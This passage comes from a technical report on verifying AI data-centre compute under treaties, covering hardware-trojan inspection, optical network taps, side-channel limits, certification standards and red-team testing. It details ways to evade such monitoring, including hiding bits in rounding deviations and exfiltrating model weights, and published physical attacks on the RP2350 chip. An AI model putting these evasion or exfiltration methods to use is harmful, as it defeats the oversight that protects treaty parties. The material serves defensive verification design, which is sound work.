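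The doubling from 299 to 598 is reliable only if each inspection is a separate chance to notice the alteration. That may be true when dust or noise hides the altered cell in some chips but not in others. If the attacker has swapped two cells that look identical, inspectors will miss the swap however many chips they dismantle, and *d* in the formula is zero. The parties need to find out why an inspection method misses changes before they rely on a larger sample.

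If someone alters the factory's masks, the stencils that print the circuits, every chip in the production run carries the change. The fraction *f* is then 1, and dismantling one chip is enough if the inspectors can recognise the change. Detailed imaging of a few chips is therefore best for catching trojans that affect the whole run, while electrical and infrared checks of every module are better for catching individual chips that somebody swapped later.

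The parties can also stop an attacker from choosing where an altered module goes. Flashbots proposes assigning chips at random, first to inspectors and then to buyers. If one of 10,000 modules contains spyware and 100 of the prover's servers hold valuable secrets, random assignment gives that module a 1% chance of ending up in one of those servers. The parties have to draw the random numbers together, after the factory has registered and sealed every module.

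Rivals may still disagree about what a destroyed chip contained. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop on this problem, points out that a half-dissolved chip can't sign a message to prove which chip it was, so an inspector could falsely claim to have found a trojan or bring in an altered chip from elsewhere. The workshop suggested doing the analysis in public, as in an election recount. Two states could each have their own laboratory present from the moment they open the sealed store.

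An operator can't convince others that its modules can be trusted by dismantling some of them itself, because it may be working with the manufacturer. The workshop also considered mixing deliberately altered chips into the sample to test whether inspectors were paying attention. An agreement would need rules for what happens if an inspector misses a test chip or reports a trojan in a chip that was supposed to be clean, and the workshop did not settle either question.

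### FPGAs and chips from rival suppliers

All these checks aim to make one chip trustworthy to both parties. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* advises against relying on this. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust and, according to Cankaya, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The alternative is to design the system so that it stays secure even if some chips are malicious.

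The parties can reduce how much they need to trust the factory by using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they configure after manufacture. The factory doesn't know where on the chip the signing circuit will be, so it can't easily prepare a trojan for it. The parties could also arrange the circuits differently in each module. Cankaya notes that FPGAs from protected supply chains are already used in air-defence communications.

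An FPGA still has permanent circuits, including those that load the configuration. A trojan there could copy or change the configuration. The software that converts a design into an FPGA configuration is usually proprietary, so the parties may have to trust that software too. FPGAs are best suited to simple functions, because the parties can realistically check every part of a circuit that compares two numbers or calculates a hash, but not every part of one that runs a general operating system.

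The module can also include two security chips, one from a supplier that the verifier trusts and one from a supplier that the prover trusts. Each chip computes the report from the same measurements, and the module releases the report only if the two results match. The prover would have to corrupt the verifier's chip as well as its own to send a false report. The matching requirement also prevents the verifier's chip from sending out stolen data unless the prover's chip produces the same output.

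This arrangement works only if honest chips always give identical results. Many signature methods include a random number, and a malicious chip could hide a few stolen bits in that number each time it signs. The module should therefore use a method that allows only one valid signature for each message and key. Each chip would sign with its own key, and the verifier would check both signatures.

The suppliers also have to be independent in practice. Two companies from rival countries may use the same factory or the same design software, and a trojan introduced there could affect both chips. SAFER PATH, an earlier research design that Cankaya cites, was meant to combine different commercial processors under a small trusted controller. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so it didn't test the protection that comes from using different hardware.

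Requiring agreement also lets either chip stop the module from reporting. If each chip has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the module has about a 2% chance of losing its ability to report. A malicious chip could cause this on purpose, and might use deliberate errors to send a signal. Each error can reveal at least one bit, so Cankaya recommends agreeing in advance on how many errors to allow before investigating. Adding a third chip and accepting any two matching results would keep the module working after one failure, but two corrupt chips could then get a false result accepted.

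None of this prevents a malicious module from harming the server it is connected to. A PCIe card that can read an accelerator's memory can usually write to it too. A prover who fears sabotage would prefer a module that receives only a copy of the data and has no physical way to send anything back.

### Monitoring the cables instead

Cankaya and colleagues apply these ideas to a whole data centre. They propose placing a network tap on every connection between the accelerators and the outside world. The tap keeps a fingerprint of everything that passes through it, which the verifier can later compare with the prover's account. The tap doesn't need to interpret the data or contain a processor that both sides trust.

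The key component is a passive optical splitter, which sends part of the light in one optical fibre into a second fibre. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together. It has no software or transistors, so either party can inspect it with a microscope. When it is combined with components that let light travel in only one direction, a party can read a signal without being able to change it.

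The tap works as follows:

1. Data leaving the accelerators passes through a "warden", which removes places where the prover could hide a message. It fills unused parts of each packet's header with zeros, replaces values that have to be unpredictable, and sends the packets at fixed times.
2. A hash processor that the verifier trusts calculates fingerprints of the packets' contents and sends only those fingerprints to the verifier.
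3. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything on the verifier's line. The prover calculates the same fingerprints from its own records, and any difference would reveal that the processor was sending something else.
4. The prover stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the prover has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check what the accelerators were doing.

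The processor could still hide information in the timing or brightness of its signals. The prover therefore passes the fingerprints through its own equipment, which converts the light to electricity and back and sends it on with new timing. A second splitter lets the verifier's processor confirm that the prover hasn't altered the fingerprints.

The unpredictable values in the warden have to come from somewhere, and whichever party chose them could use them to send hidden messages. The parties therefore generate them together. The prover's device picks a random number *a* and the verifier's device picks *b*. Each first sends the other a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its choice without revealing it. They then reveal both numbers and combine them bit by bit:

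*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If either party chose its number at random, the result is random too. Without the commitments, the party that revealed its number last could control the result. Both parties can then use splitters to check that the warden inserts the agreed values.

The case for this approach is strong. Neither party has to prove that a chip contains no trojan, which nobody knows how to do with certainty. The parties inspect glass and cables, and each relies only on its own processors. The prover can see every bit sent to the verifier, which addresses the fear of spying better than any inspection of a sealed module could. The taps also work with existing accelerators, and a large site would need far fewer taps than server modules.

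Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months from parts already on sale. Their simulation ran at only about 39 megabits a second, but other researchers have built wardens that handle 100 gigabits a second. The complete system still needs testing with real hardware and skilled attackers.

A retrofitted module could borrow the most useful part of the design by sending its reports out of the enclosure through an optical fibre with a splitter. The prover could then read each report and block any other signal. The module would still need access to the server, and the prover would still have to make sure that the module had no hidden radio.

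### What the taps still require

**Guards and inspections.** Cankaya assumes continuous physical monitoring of the data centre, with cameras, sensors or guards from several backgrounds, because tamper protection is unlikely to stop the most capable states in the near future. Seals and PUFs are only additional layers. Somebody also has to inspect the splitters and check that nobody has rewired the taps. This may be acceptable at a commercial data centre, but a government might refuse to let foreign guards stay at a military one. A verifier with less access has to depend more on a tamper-responsive module.

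**The taps must cover every connection.** A single hidden fibre around them would defeat them. Taps at the edge of the data centre also can't detect work that stays inside it. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limitation and aim to stop the prover from getting the results out. They suggest adding taps between the servers to detect secret work, but those connections are much faster and more expensive to monitor. They place no limit on hidden messages entering the data centre, because ordinary user requests offer too many places to hide them.

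**Control of side channels.** A prover could try to send results by radio, by sound, or through the power cables and cooling water. MIRI cites an attack that used ordinary computer memory as a radio transmitter and sent 100,000 bits a second through 15 centimetres of concrete. Specially built transmitters have sent 17 million bits a second through steel as vibrations. The maximum rate of any such channel depends on its range of frequencies *B* and the ratio of signal to noise, *SNR*:

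*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *SNR*)

The verifier can reduce the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and raise the noise with jammers. Limiting a radio channel with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz to 1,000 bits a second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. MIRI notes that some existing enclosures already weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion, and estimates that the parts for a full set of defences would cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster. MIRI's findings come from a three-week survey, and nobody has tested the full set against an attacker.

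MIRI would tolerate a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, but sending a 1,000-word answer, which is about 48,000 bits, would take ten seconds. The limit therefore protects against the theft of large models and makes it very difficult to coordinate a training run across separate sites. It does much less to stop a prover from secretly using a model to answer a few important questions.

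A fingerprint proves only that the prover hasn't changed its records since the fingerprint was taken. To check whether those records describe the real work, the secure facility has to repeat a sample of the calculations and see whether it gets the same output. Small rounding differences between accelerators can change a model's answer, so the facility has to accept slight deviations, and a prover could hide messages in them.

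Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word). At that rate, 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second would provide 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. They consider it the largest remaining gap by far. Some AI developers have recently made their models' calculations exactly repeatable with little loss of speed. This could nearly close the gap, but the prover would have to record every relevant setting, including which requests the accelerators processed together.

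The facility needs powerful computers that handle the prover's secrets and produce a verdict the verifier can believe. These computers are much more complicated than a tap, so they have more places to hide a trojan. Cankaya proposes that each party bring its own, keep them disconnected from outside networks, and release a verdict only if the two sets agree. If the sets disagree, the parties have to work out whether the cause was cheating, sabotage or an ordinary fault, and Cankaya leaves the procedure for that to future negotiations.

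## Testing by red teams and outside laboratories

A module can match its approved design exactly and still be easy to break into, so the parties can hire a red team, specialists who attack the module as a real adversary would. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that this team found no way in with the skills, time, equipment, samples and information it had.

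A failed attack can be weak evidence that a device is secure, as shown by the RP2350, a small chip made by the British company Raspberry Pi. In August 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip within a month. When nobody did, it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. The chip was no weaker during the extension, but Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that four entrants then succeeded.

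### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3, the current version of the US government standard under which IBM certified the 4758, has four levels. According to atsec (2019), a security testing company, level 1 requires production-grade components and level 2 adds an opaque cover that shows evidence of tampering. Tamper response begins at level 3. The table combines atsec's summary with AMD's *Physical Security*.

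| Physical requirement | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Strong enclosure or coating that prevents direct probing through openings | As level 3 |
| Detection and response | On covers and doors, with immediate erasure of unencrypted secrets | Across the entire enclosure |
| Seals | Individually numbered or otherwise identifiable | As level 3 |
| Abnormal temperature and voltage | Either circuits that respond, or tests showing that the secrets stay safe | Circuits that respond |
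| Deliberately induced faults | No specific protection | Specific protection |

An attestation module in a prover's building needs at least level 4 protections, because a level 3 module has to respond when someone opens its cover, but not necessarily when someone drills through its casing.

The manufacturer chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, which checks the module against the standard's requirements. The laboratory sends its results to a programme run by NIST and the Canadian government, which issues the certificate. The certificate applies only to particular hardware and firmware versions, and only to what lies inside a boundary the manufacturer defines. It also gives separate ratings for areas such as physical security and authentication. The overall level is the lowest of these ratings, so a verifier should look at the physical security rating instead.

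The few companies that have made level 4 products include IBM, with the 4758 and its successors, and the US company Private Machines. A certificate may no longer be current, because NIST scheduled the remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026. US agencies can keep using modules on that list in existing systems but should not buy them for new ones. Anyone planning to build on a level 4 product therefore needs to look up the exact model and version in NIST's database and check which standard the laboratory used.

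Even a current certificate for a small module provides little evidence about the server around it. If the boundary encloses a PCIe card, the laboratory has tested whether the card erases its keys when someone drills into it. That test is valuable, but the laboratory has not tested whether the prover can feed the card false memory contents, move it to another server or run work that bypasses it. A manufacturer could draw the boundary around the whole server instead, but would then have to detect tampering across an enclosure with openings for coolant, power and network cables.

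No outside laboratory appears to have published an assessment of a tamper-responsive enclosure for an AI server. The closest public evidence comes from researchers' tests of their own sensors, such as the ten-day radio trial in a Dell server.

### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria, which many governments accept, lets the manufacturer state what its product protects and against whom. The manufacturer often starts from a protection profile, a published set of requirements for that type of product. The laboratory then looks for practical attacks and scores each one by difficulty. The table applies the general scoring method to an imaginary attack on two identical modules. Each attack takes one expert three weeks and requires specialised equipment. The first module belongs to a bank, which guards it and keeps the design confidential, while the second is in a prover's own building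 and has a public design.

| Factor | Possible points | Bank's module | Treaty module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (none) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) to 11 (known to very few people) | 7 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made tools) | 4 | 4 |
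| Total | | 25 | 14 |

If a product's easiest known attack scores 25 or more, the laboratory rates the product as resistant to attackers with "high" potential. A score of 14 to 19 earns only "enhanced-basic", two grades lower. The same attack on the same hardware can score lower when the attacker is a prover with unlimited access and full design knowledge, so a module rated excellent for banking could be rated mediocre under a treaty. The verifier should ask for the points behind the grade and recalculate them for such a prover.

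A single total also doesn't distinguish between finding an attack and repeating it. Evaluators of smart cards and of hardware in protective boxes use special tables that score these stages separately, and the separate scores are more useful for estimating the cost of attacking a whole fleet.

### Certified payment terminals that failed

Certification can also miss simple attacks. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined two card terminals that were common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought theirs online for less than $20 each. Both models had passed an evaluation by Visa, which required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions:

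- Defeating the tamper detection costs more than $25,000 per terminal.
- The terminal detects a device planted to steal PINs.
- Planting such a device takes more than ten hours.
- Planting such a device costs more than $25,000.

Neither terminal met any of them. The team used household items and a short piece of wire to capture card details and PINs without setting off the tamper detection. With practice, they could attach the wire in minutes. They repeated the attack on a working terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme, with the consent of the shop's owner and the journalist whose card they used.

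The terminals protected their own cryptographic keys fairly well, but the customer's card and the terminal exchanged the PIN and card details unencrypted, over a connection that the tamper sensors didn't adequately cover. British banks had chosen cheaper cards that couldn't encrypt the PIN, which Drimer and colleagues estimate saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts. An industry insider told them that the engineers of a closely related product had met or exceeded best practice for each component. Nobody had explained to those engineers what the rest of the system needed their component to protect. The specifications and test documents ran to more than 3,600 pages, but no single document described the security of the whole system.

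An attestation module could fail in the same way if the prover falsifies the readings it signs, even though its signing key stays safe. Drimer and colleagues recommend a security document of only a few pages that lists each protective boundary, what crosses it, and what each side assumes about the other. For a retrofit, it would list every cable, pipe and connector between the module, the accelerators and the outside world.

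The team sent a draft of its findings to the companies and authorities in November 2007. Ingenico didn't answer the team's questions, and Visa didn't acknowledge the draft. Verifone, which by then owned Dione, passed responsibility to others. APACS, the banks' trade association, denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in use. It also refused to name the laboratory that had evaluated the Ingenico model under Common Criteria.

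GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria certification in the UK, said instead that the Ingenico terminal had been "evaluated" but never "certified". GCHQ had therefore not supervised the work, and the rule requiring public reports on certified products did not apply. GCHQ didn't object to companies advertising uncertified products as "Common Criteria Evaluated". A government buying attestation modules should therefore ask for both a certificate and the public report.

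### The public challenge to the RP2350

Raspberry Pi treated outside testing very differently. Its RP2350 is a general-purpose chip that costs about a dollar and has no tamper-detecting enclosure, so it is much easier to break than a complete module. But it has several features that a module's security chip would also need, including signed startup code, permanent memory for keys and circuits that detect voltage disturbances.

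The company had offered a single $20,000 prize but paid each of the four winners the full amount. It also hired the security firm Hextree, which found another weakness. All five attacks required physical access to the chip.

| Team | What the attack achieved | Main equipment | Fixed in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Restored disabled debugging and read the secret | Control of one power supply pin | Yes |
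| Marius Muench | Ran unsigned software | Equipment for disturbing the supply voltage | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Made the signature check accept unsigned software | A laser system built on a limited budget | Yes |
| IOActive | Read stored bits, combined in pairs | A focused ion beam | No |
| Hextree | Read protected memory | Equipment for producing electromagnetic pulses | Yes |

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a joint account by the winners and Hextree, reports that the attacks succeeded despite circuits designed to stop them. Muench's entry took several months and included many dead ends, so a laboratory with a two-week contract could easily have missed the attack.

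IOActive's result matters most for other products. The chip keeps its keys in antifuse memory, which stores a bit by permanently breaking through a very thin layer of insulation. Manufacturers had advertised such memory as almost impossible to read from outside, and at least one well-known security testing firm assumed it was safe. The published alternative was to cut out and image the memory cells individually. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of that at more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key.

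The IOActive team needed two practice chips and about three days to work out how the memory was arranged. After that, an attacker needs only one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours with the ion beam. The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory rents one to companies for $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for staff assistance, so five hours with assistance would cost $1,825. A security rating based on the older method would have overestimated the price of the attack by a factor of hundreds, not counting the cost of preparing the chip.

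The attack shows whether at least one bit in a pair is set, but not which one. Zonenberg and colleagues expect many products to store a key in one half of a memory page and leave the other half blank, in which case the attacker recovers the whole key. They suggest storing the opposite of each key bit in the other half, which makes every pair look the same, but warn that improved versions of the attack could probably defeat this. They also recommend giving each device its own key.

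Raspberry Pi published the findings and admitted that it had overestimated its voltage detectors and the difficulty of laser attacks. It announced a revised chip in *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* in July 2025, less than a year after the original. The company had already stopped making the old version and withdrawn the unsold stock. The revision fixed four of the five weaknesses but left the memory itself unchanged.

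In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, another researcher, Plin (2026), broke the revised chip by using a laser to restore permanently disabled debugging and then reading a 128-bit test secret. The equipment cost about $250,000, and the attacker has to expose the back of the chip. Finding where to aim took days of imaging, but once the laser was calibrated, restoring debug access took as little as five seconds. Firmware can't fully prevent the attack. Plin calibrated the laser on an unlocked chip, then locked and attacked that same chip. An attacker who receives a chip already locked would have to find out whether settings from another chip work on it.

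Raspberry Pi launched a second challenge in July 2025, to recover an encryption key from the chip's power consumption. Almost six months later, nobody had won. Raspberry Pi then removed one of the defences to make the task easier and moved the deadline to 31 October 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*). The lack of a winner in those first months is encouraging but hard to interpret, because nobody recorded how many people tried, how skilled they were or how long they spent.

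### A red-team programme for a retrofitted module

The parties should begin by writing claims that a red team could prove wrong, which the team's contract can record. One such claim is that a team with three months, $250,000 of equipment and 30 modules can't obtain a signing key, or make an installed module sign a false report, without the verifier noticing. "The enclosure is tamper-proof" is too vague. The prover needs claims of its own, for example that the module sends out only the agreed reports and that nobody can trigger its tamper response remotely.

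The parties can then test against the three tiers of attacker described earlier. The figures below are one possible plan.

| Attacker | Time | Equipment | Modules to sacrifice | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding its duties | 1 month | $10,000 | 10 | Public documents |
| Well-funded group | 3 months | $250,000 | 30 | Full design |
| State | 12 months | A failure-analysis laboratory | 60 | Full design and unsealed modules |

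The red team needs many modules because attackers learn by making mistakes, and most mistakes erase a module's keys or ruin its enclosure. A team with only two modules would have to stop after two such mistakes, while a prover with thousands of servers could find ways to practise on more. The 100 modules in this plan cost $500,000, at $5,000 each. Using a complete $300,000 server for each test would add $30 million. For most physical tests, the team can instead replace the accelerators with electric heaters that produce the same heat, and reserve a few working servers for attacks on the module's readings.

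If money allows, two teams with similar skills should attack the same version of the module, one with the full design and one without. If the informed team succeeds in a week and the other fails after three months, the protection depends heavily on secrecy. The parties should rely on the informed team's result, since a prover can study the module for years. If they can afford only one team, they should give it the full design.

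For each successful attack, the team should record what it obtained, how long preparation took, how many modules it ruined, what attacking another module would cost and whether any alarm went off. A different team should then repeat the attack on new modules using only the written notes. This would show whether the method depends on one person's skill or one unusual module, which can't be determined from Plin's single chip.

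The programme also has to test the inspectors. An independent coordinator could prepare 60 modules, secretly alter 30 of them and give all 60 to inspectors without revealing how many were altered. The unaltered modules should go through the same shipping, handling and temperature changes as the altered ones, because inspectors might otherwise recognise the altered ones by their fingerprints and scratches.

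Including untouched modules prevents inspectors from getting a perfect score by calling everything suspicious. Suppose they identify all 30 altered modules but also flag 6 of the 30 untouched ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. At that rate, they would wrongly flag about 2,500 servers in a fleet of 12,500. The coordinator should report missed alterations and false alarms separately. The coordinator should also run a similar trial of the module's own sensors, using live modules and a mixture of real intrusions and ordinary events, such as fan failures and nearby repairs.

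Testers should attack the module again after every significant change, because a new resin, a different sensor supplier or a firmware update that raises an alarm threshold can reopen an old weakness or create a new one. The original team should repeat its successful attacks to check the repairs. A new team should also get a fixed period to attack the revised module from scratch, because the original team may keep looking where it succeeded before.

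### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that the sensors or inspectors miss a fraction *p* of intrusions. If the trials are independent, the probability that they catch all *n* intrusions is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The largest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives:

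*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 30 intrusions and no misses, the parties can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 10%. Only the altered modules count towards *n*, so the blind trial with 60 modules gives 30 detection trials. The table shows the exact limits and how much they rise after one miss.

| Intrusions tested | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
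|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

As with random inspections, a 10% miss rate is a much bigger problem for theft than for large-scale cheating. If each intrusion has an independent 10% chance of escaping detection, a prover that tampers with five servers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of avoiding detection every time, but a thief who opens only one has a 1 in 10 chance. Showing that the miss rate is low enough to deter the thief would take hundreds of trials.

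### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that the intrusions in the test and future intrusions are random samples from the same population. A real attacker practises in private, discards the methods that trigger alarms and uses the best one that remains. If that method defeats one module because of a blind spot in the design, it will probably defeat the next 1,000. The calculation for five servers then doesn't apply, because the five outcomes aren't independent.

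Suppose a red team tries three methods ten times each and the module detects all 30 intrusions. If the methods are very different, ten trials without a miss only limit the miss rate for each method to at most 26%. The trials set no limit for an untested fourth method. IOActive's attack used such a new method, and testers could not have predicted it from any number of failed attempts with older techniques.

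Having many ideas also helps the attacker. If an attacker can think of 20 different methods, and each independently has a 5% chance of working reliably, the probability that at least one works is 64%:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

Repeating one intrusion hundreds of times measures how reliably a sensor detects it. But once that rate is known, more repetitions add little protection against an attacker who can switch methods. The rest of the budget is better spent on teams with different backgrounds, such as chip analysis, radio engineering and lock-picking, who are free to change their approach after each failure. The final report should list the methods tried, the 95% limit for each method tested, and the hours of testing since the last new weakness was found. If a team found a weakness in its final week, the parties should extend the test.

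### Who should do the testing

A manufacturer that chooses and pays its own laboratory has a reason to pick a lenient one, which Drimer and colleagues describe as a race to the bottom. Government bodies license the laboratories, but in 2008 the team found no sign that such a body had ever withdrawn a licence, possibly because doing so would damage confidence in the whole system. They thought the people who rely on a product should ideally evaluate it themselves, and a hostile laboratory would be the next best choice.

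Rival states can easily supply hostile laboratories. The verifier has a strong interest in finding ways to steal keys or falsify reports, and the prover in finding hidden transmitters or remote shutdown commands. Each could test modules chosen at random from the same batch for the failures that would hurt it most.

Testing by red teams and outside laboratories works less well if each state verifies the other, because a state that finds a way to falsify attestation reports could keep the method secret and use it on its own servers. Its laboratory might report minor weaknesses to appear diligent and withhold the serious one. The parties therefore also need assessors who gain more by reporting a weakness than by hiding it.

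A neutral laboratory could do this testing if neither the manufacturer nor a single government controls its income. The parties could pay into a joint fund, draw the laboratory at random from an agreed list and pay the same fee whatever the result. The laboratory should send its findings to both parties at the same time, and should not sell design advice to the manufacturer. A second laboratory could repeat part of the work. Finding suitable staff may be difficult, because many people with experience of state-level attacks have worked for a government or a chip company.

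Public prizes attract people whom no laboratory would have hired. Drimer and colleagues proposed rewards of $10,000 for each weakness found in a product evaluated at Common Criteria's assurance level 3, and $100,000 at level 4. (These levels measure how thorough the evaluation is, and are unrelated to the FIPS levels.) The bodies that license the laboratories would pay the rewards, so careless evaluations would cost them money. People competing for a $20,000 prize found serious flaws in the RP2350, but that prize is less than a tenth of the cost of the equipment that Plin used. A state could also pay far more for a secret method of defeating a treaty. Prizes are therefore better for finding weaknesses that companies and small groups could exploit than for showing that a module can withstand attack by a state.

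### Reporting weaknesses safely

The parties should agree on how weaknesses will be disclosed before testing begins, because whoever learns of a weakness first gains an advantage. Raspberry Pi's (2024) rules for the first RP2350 challenge gave the company broad rights to publish entries and use them to improve its products. For a treaty module, both states should have equal rights to the results, even if the manufacturer is from one of them.

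Some information is safe to release at once, including the claims and version tested, the time and equipment allowed, the number of modules used, how many attacks succeeded, and what resources they took. Outsiders can use these details to judge the test without learning how to repeat an attack. The secrets of individual modules should stay confidential permanently.

Deciding whether to publish detailed instructions is harder. Zonenberg and colleagues published their map of the RP2350's memory because reconstructing it had taken them only three days, so secrecy would hardly have delayed a serious attacker. If a method took a year to develop and works on every installed module, the parties have good reason to withhold it until they have a fix.

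Researchers usually give manufacturers weeks or months of notice before publishing an attack. IOActive reported its attack in September 2024, and the public learned of it in January 2025. Plin informed Raspberry Pi of the laser attack on 28 July 2026, and Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) appeared 52 days later. Neither period would be long enough to replace hardware sealed inside a large fleet. At the installation rate estimated earlier, replacing 12,500 modules would take about a year, even if the new ones were ready to ship. During that year, the parties would have to rely more on guards, cameras and random inspections, and treat reports from the old modules as weaker evidence.
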